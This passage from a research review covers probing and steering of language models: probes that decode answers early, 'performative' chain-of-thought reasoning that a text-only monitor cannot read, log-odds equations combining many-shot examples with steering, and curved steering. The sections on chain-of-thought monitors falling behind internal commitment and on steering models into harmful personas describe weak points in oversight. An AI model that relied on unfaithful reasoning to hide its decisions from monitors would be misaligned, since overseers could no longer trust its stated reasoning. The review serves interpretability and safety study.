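Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The data fit that, but they come from only four questions, which the group chose because the model was unsure of the answer. Neighbouring tokens in one text are also not independent observations. Above all, the correlation doesn't show that the model represents its alternatives. Once the model has written "loss", the text is evidence against a profit, which could both make that answer less likely and weaken the steering vector.

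The second experiment tests representation more directly. For ten AQuA questions, the group trained a linear probe, a simple model that computes a weighted sum of activations, to predict the outcome distribution at each token. They scored its predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution is exactly right. They also trained a probe on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, as it processed the same text. If the information were only in the words, the two probes should do about equally well.

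The probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.11 and the one on Gemma's scored 0.19, where lower is better. Always guessing the most common answer scored 0.85. Another model reading the text can therefore get most of the predictable information, though a smaller part seems specific to Llama. That part could instead reflect a difference in quality, since the two models differ in size. Because the group tested the probes on held-out tokens rather than new questions, a probe could do well by interpolating between nearby positions.

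Later work gives stronger evidence on this last point. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, trained linear probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another, in four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Partway through the reasoning, the probes predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy which of two behaviours, such as refusing or complying, was more likely. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse at this. This matters for Zur and colleagues' steering vectors because they came mostly from late tokens, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text.

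### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad intentions or faulty logic by reading them. If a model has settled on an answer early, much of that text may reveal little about how it reached that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues call such text "performative" in *Reasoning Theater*, which they presented at ICML 2026. Bigelow is the fifth of the paper's eight authors, seven of whom list Goodfire as their affiliation.

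They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final answer from part of its reasoning in three ways:

- A probe reads the activations. It combines many token positions, because the answer is rarely readable at any single one. On MMLU questions it was right 88% of the time on average, against 32% for a probe limited to one token and 25% for guessing.
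- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the same model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the written reasoning and judges which answer it favours, if any.

On MMLU, where many questions need little more than recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved at the same rate. It also shows the results of stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident and using the probe's answer. The figures for how much reasoning this saved come from Goodfire's own summary, *Reasoning Theater*, and those for DeepSeek-R1 use a threshold of 95% confidence.

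| Model and questions | Difference in slope, probe and monitor | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, stopping early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 80% confidence saved half the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy.

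The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. Some of the early gap also arises because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to give no answer when in doubt. Goodfire says that "performative" does not imply deception. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it does not particularly encourage a model to stop writing once its answer is settled.

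Two examples show both kinds of reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, a probe predicted its answer with over 90% confidence before it began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the Python 2 answer. At step 38 the model identified that the question specified Python 3, and its written answer and the probe's prediction changed together.

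To see which kind is typical of backtracking, Boppana and colleagues counted the steps where a model corrected itself, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe stayed at 90% confidence or more throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the other responses. Backtracking is thus an imperfect sign of real uncertainty. The abstract's claim that it occurs "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is too strong for a twofold difference. The group also could not reliably match individual backtracking steps to shifts in the probe. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow these shifts on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and the pattern changed with the window size.

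Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, are more sceptical of late rechecking. They made three other reasoning models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning, and usually found one sentence at which the final answer suddenly became the most likely. The models often hedged and rechecked after that sentence, but this had almost no effect on the answer. When they altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases if the changes came after that sentence and 61% if they came before. Where the sentence occurred depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

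A probe can also succeed by detecting the option a model is about to mention rather than its final answer. When a model is about to write "option B", its activations have to carry "B", whether or not B will be its final choice. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the next option mentioned and for the final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong option in a synthetic puzzle, the probes identified that option 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time, near chance. Their test closest to *Reasoning Theater*, which used Qwen3-8B on MMLU and a probe that combined many positions, gave the opposite result: the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* also count against this explanation on MMLU, since they come from the model itself rather than a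 probe and were often right from the start.

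## Measuring and steering a model's beliefs

Examples in a prompt and activation steering can both change a language model's behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics*, Bigelow and colleagues argue that both methods work by changing the model's belief in a latent concept. The group revised the paper in March 2026 and presented it at ICML that year.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

According to Bigelow and colleagues, each example in a prompt adds evidence for a concept, while steering changes the concept's prior probability. In log-odds, the two effects simply add up:

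log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

- o(c | x) is the odds of concept c given the prompt x, meaning its probability divided by the probability of the alternative.
- b is the log prior odds, before any examples or steering.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a is the amount that each unit of it adds.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they carry.
- α makes each further example count for less than the one before. At α = 0, they all count equally.

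In the simple case where α = 0, suppose the log-odds start at −4, a probability of about 2%, and each example adds 0.5. After eight examples the log-odds reach 0, so the concept and its alternative are equally likely. If steering adds 2, this takes only four examples. Without steering, the probability rises from 12% to 88% between the fourth example and the twelfth, an S-shaped curve like those in the coin-flip experiments.

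The general formula for the balance point, or transition point, is:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering saves more examples when α is larger. With α = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the model would need 64 examples without steering and 16 with it.

The evidence term starts from the assumption that a concept loses probability in proportion to the number of examples that contradict it. Every example in the main experiments fitted the target concept, so the evidence against the alternative should grow linearly with the number of examples. Cem Anil and colleagues had found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that it grows more slowly in practice, so Bigelow and colleagues added α to allow for this.

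For the steering term, they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as one direction in its activations. A simple classifier can then calculate the concept's log-odds as a weighted sum of the activations. Moving the activations by m along the concept's direction changes that sum by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. This is why they describe steering as a change in the prior, though it could also be described mathematically as a fixed piece of extra evidence. Under either description, steering should add the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the model has read.

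### How well the equation predicts behaviour

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five datasets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and one answer fitted a particular persona. Three personas had harmful personality traits and two held nihilistic views. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona.

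The group used 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 prompts, then fitted a, b, γ and α to the averages. To check the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths.

| Model and task | Correlation, held-out averages | Correlation, transition points |
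|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already favoured | 0.87 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, swapped labels | 0.96 | – |

In the last task, the model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative after the prompt swapped the meanings of the labels.

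These are strong results for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the test was largely interpolation, because the equation had been fitted to data from the same persona, the same prompt lengths and nearby steering strengths. A high overall correlation is also easier to get when many of the averages are close to 1, as they are with longer prompts. Predicting the transition points is a harder test, because it requires placing the steep part of the curve correctly. These points also matter most for safety, since near them a few more examples can switch a model from refusing a persona to adopting it.

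When steering is too strong, the equation fails and the answers drift towards 50%, even after many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to help control what a model learns during further training, but only in the range where prompts and steering change the outputs predictably.

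*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. A steered model and a prompted model can therefore give the same answer from different activations. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to answers, so its success does not show that steering and prompting do the same thing inside the network.

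### From a single direction to a curve

One direction may be enough for a concept that is either present or absent, but it is less obviously enough for a quantity with many possible values. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied such a quantity in *The Shape of Beliefs* by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), without describing the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true mean and standard deviation, a measure of spread.

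The researchers then compared the model's activations for different distributions. As the mean increased from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed, the activations followed a smooth curve. Changing the spread with the mean fixed produced a second curve, at roughly a right angle to the first. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

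Using standard steering, Sarfati and colleagues took the average activations for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. This could bring the predicted mean to 500, as intended, but it also made the spread much too wide. For example, if half the numbers cluster around 300 and half around 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, the overall mean is 500 but the overall standard deviation is about 224. When the researchers moved the activations along the bent curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100.

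They also trained nine linear probes, each for a different mean. The probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained on one part of the curve worked poorly further along it. Linear probes can thus identify a property easily even though no single direction represents all its values. Steering with a direction that changed gradually from probe to probe also preserved the spread, but only over part of the range, roughly 300 to 500.

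An independent researcher repeated the study in May 2026 and again found the curves, the slow adjustment of the spread and the advantage of steering along the curve. Two findings about the probes were less robust. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that they could closely estimate the probe for an intermediate mean from the probes for neighbouring means, but the match was much weaker in the reproduction, even with the group's own code. The original probes also seemed to need fewer dimensions at the last layer than just before it, but this drop disappeared when the researcher trained them with a different optimisation method. Neither problem affects the main result about steering. The larger limitation is that the experiment involved only numbers, and the researchers knew in advance which quantities to look for.

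Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended the idea to weekdays, months, letters and ages. Bigelow is eighth of the paper's 16 authors. The group asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, then fitted one curve to the activations and another to the output probabilities. Distances along the two curves were closely correlated, at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other three. Straight-line distances between activations were less closely correlated, at 0.36 to 0.89. Steering along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday, while straight-line steering made it jump between non-adjacent days. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and these lay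 closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. This is causal evidence that the curve's shape affects the model's outputs, though again for concepts whose order the researchers already knew.

### Following a model's beliefs through a story

Bigelow and colleagues then applied the geometric approach to ordinary prose in *Stories in Space*, which combines Bayesian inference with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. In that theory, a group of related concepts forms a space with a few dimensions, each concept occupies a region, and distance measures how different two things are. Bigelow and colleagues define a conceptual belief space as the set of probability distributions over such a space. For example, a reader who is unsure how sad a story is has a distribution over degrees of sadness. As the story goes on, that distribution changes, tracing a path through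 the belief space.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B short, machine-written stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, each from 0 to 10. Each score was an average of the eleven possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave them, then rescaled to between 0 and 1. In one story, a boy called Samuel falls down a hole and finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave. The happiness score dropped when he fell, the sadness score rose when he found the creatures, and both changes reversed once he freed them.

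The experiments show how the average rating moves but reveal little about the model's uncertainty, which the theory also describes. An average of 5 could mean that the model was sure of a 5 or that it considered 0 and 10 equally likely.

To test whether the same information was present when the model wasn't asked for it, the group fed the model only the story and trained linear probes on its activations. On new stories, the probes predicted the emotion scores with a typical error of 0.09, just under one point on the original scale. The error was also 0.09 for six genres, and it was 0.11 for six arbitrary concepts, such as animals and magic.

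The group then used a standard program to reduce the scores and the activations to two-dimensional maps that keep similar points close together. They built the maps from the sentences that scored highest for each concept and measured the distances between concepts on both. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. The emotion map also resembled one based on people's ratings of emotion words for pleasantness and intensity in a 1977 study, with a correlation of 0.93.

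These numbers are less precise than they look, because six concepts give only 15 distances, and the distances are not independent: moving one concept changes five of them. The arbitrary concepts, included as a comparison, still had a correlation of 0.71. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the concepts overlap in the stories, where talking animals are often magical. A match between the two maps is therefore weak evidence that a set of concepts forms a natural group.

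Steering separated the arbitrary concepts from the others more clearly. Pushing the model towards sadness also raised its anger scores and lowered its happiness scores. In general, the closer two emotions were on the behaviour map, the more steering one shifted the other, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.42 for genres, and the map did not predict these side effects for the arbitrary concepts. Steering by adding a probe's direction at one layer had almost no lasting effect because later layers cancelled it, so the group had to add it across seven layers. A vector made from the difference between two average activations worked at a single layer and caused fewer side effects, but its maximum effect on the target emotion was smaller.

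Both methods still steer in straight lines. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether following the curved map would avoid the side effects, as it did with the bell curves. They warn in a footnote that their set of concepts is fairly limited, since psychologists have proposed a hierarchy of emotions with 135 nodes. They chose the concepts by hand, and each rating applied to the whole story rather than to a character in it. The work they cite on similarities between emotions in models and in people includes *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), which Bigelow wrote with Bo Zhao, Maya Okawa and others.

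### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

All this work treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference or something close to it, a common but disputed view. The best-known challenge is Falck, Wang and Holmes's *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), which looked for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant.

Under the martingale property, a learner cannot gain information from data it generated itself. Suppose a model has read 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. It then generates the next flip and predicts again. Its probability for heads might rise to 62% if it generated heads, or fall to 57% if it generated tails. The average is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 57% = 60%, the same as before, so the property holds. If the probability rose to 66% after heads instead, the average would be 62.4%, and the model's prediction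 would have shifted on average without any new information.

Falck and colleagues tested models that included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the models generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version about patients' symptoms. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

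This rules out exact Bayesian inference in those models on those tasks. It is weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian inference, because a small error at each step can build up over a long sequence, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) raises the related problem that when researchers see only samples of a model's output, it is hard to distinguish a change in its beliefs from an artefact of the sampling.

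Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the exact claim is false and measure the size of the errors. They express prediction loss in bits, where predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of one bit. After 256 observations of a two-way outcome, a slightly smoothed version of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions was only 0.020 bits per observation worse than the Bayesian ideal, and the 14-billion-weight version was 0.011 bits worse. With that many observations, copying the observed frequencies would give nearly the same predictions as the Bayesian ideal, so these results can't settle the question. Fewer observations allow a more useful comparison, and there the models' predictions, averaged over different orders of the same data, were clearly closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the raw frequencies.

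Chlon and colleagues say their results do not show that models contain literal posterior distributions. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) similarly argues that good average predictions are not enough to establish Bayesian behaviour. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models answering without step-by-step reasoning failed to compute accurate posteriors when researchers stated the hypotheses, priors and evidence explicitly. A model may therefore predict a sequence in a nearly Bayesian way and still be bad at applying Bayes' rule when asked.

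Theory does not settle the matter for real prompts either. Xie and colleagues' original result applies to an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial data, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

Bigelow and colleagues go further than their data in *Belief Dynamics* when they write of "a common Bayesian mechanism" behind prompting and steering. Their experiments give good evidence that the two influences add together in log-odds, but much weaker evidence about the process that adds them. Their equation has the form of a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Any system that combined examples and steering in this way would fit it, whether or not it performed Bayesian inference. They estimated the prior and the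 strength of the evidence from the same behaviour they wanted to explain, and α came from an observed pattern rather than from Bayes' rule. They acknowledge that the equation fits average behaviour better than individual responses, and that they do not know how a model would carry out the inference.

A stronger test would measure how a model's belief responds to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) notes that Bigelow and colleagues matched prompting and steering by the model's current answers, which can hide how much evidence lies behind them. For example, suppose one learner has seen one head in two coin flips and another has seen 100 heads in 200. If both started with no preference among the coin's possible biases, both give heads a probability of 50%. After five more heads, the first should move to 78% and the second to only 51%. If steering changes a prior and examples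 add evidence, giving the model new evidence after each should similarly show how firmly it holds the resulting belief.
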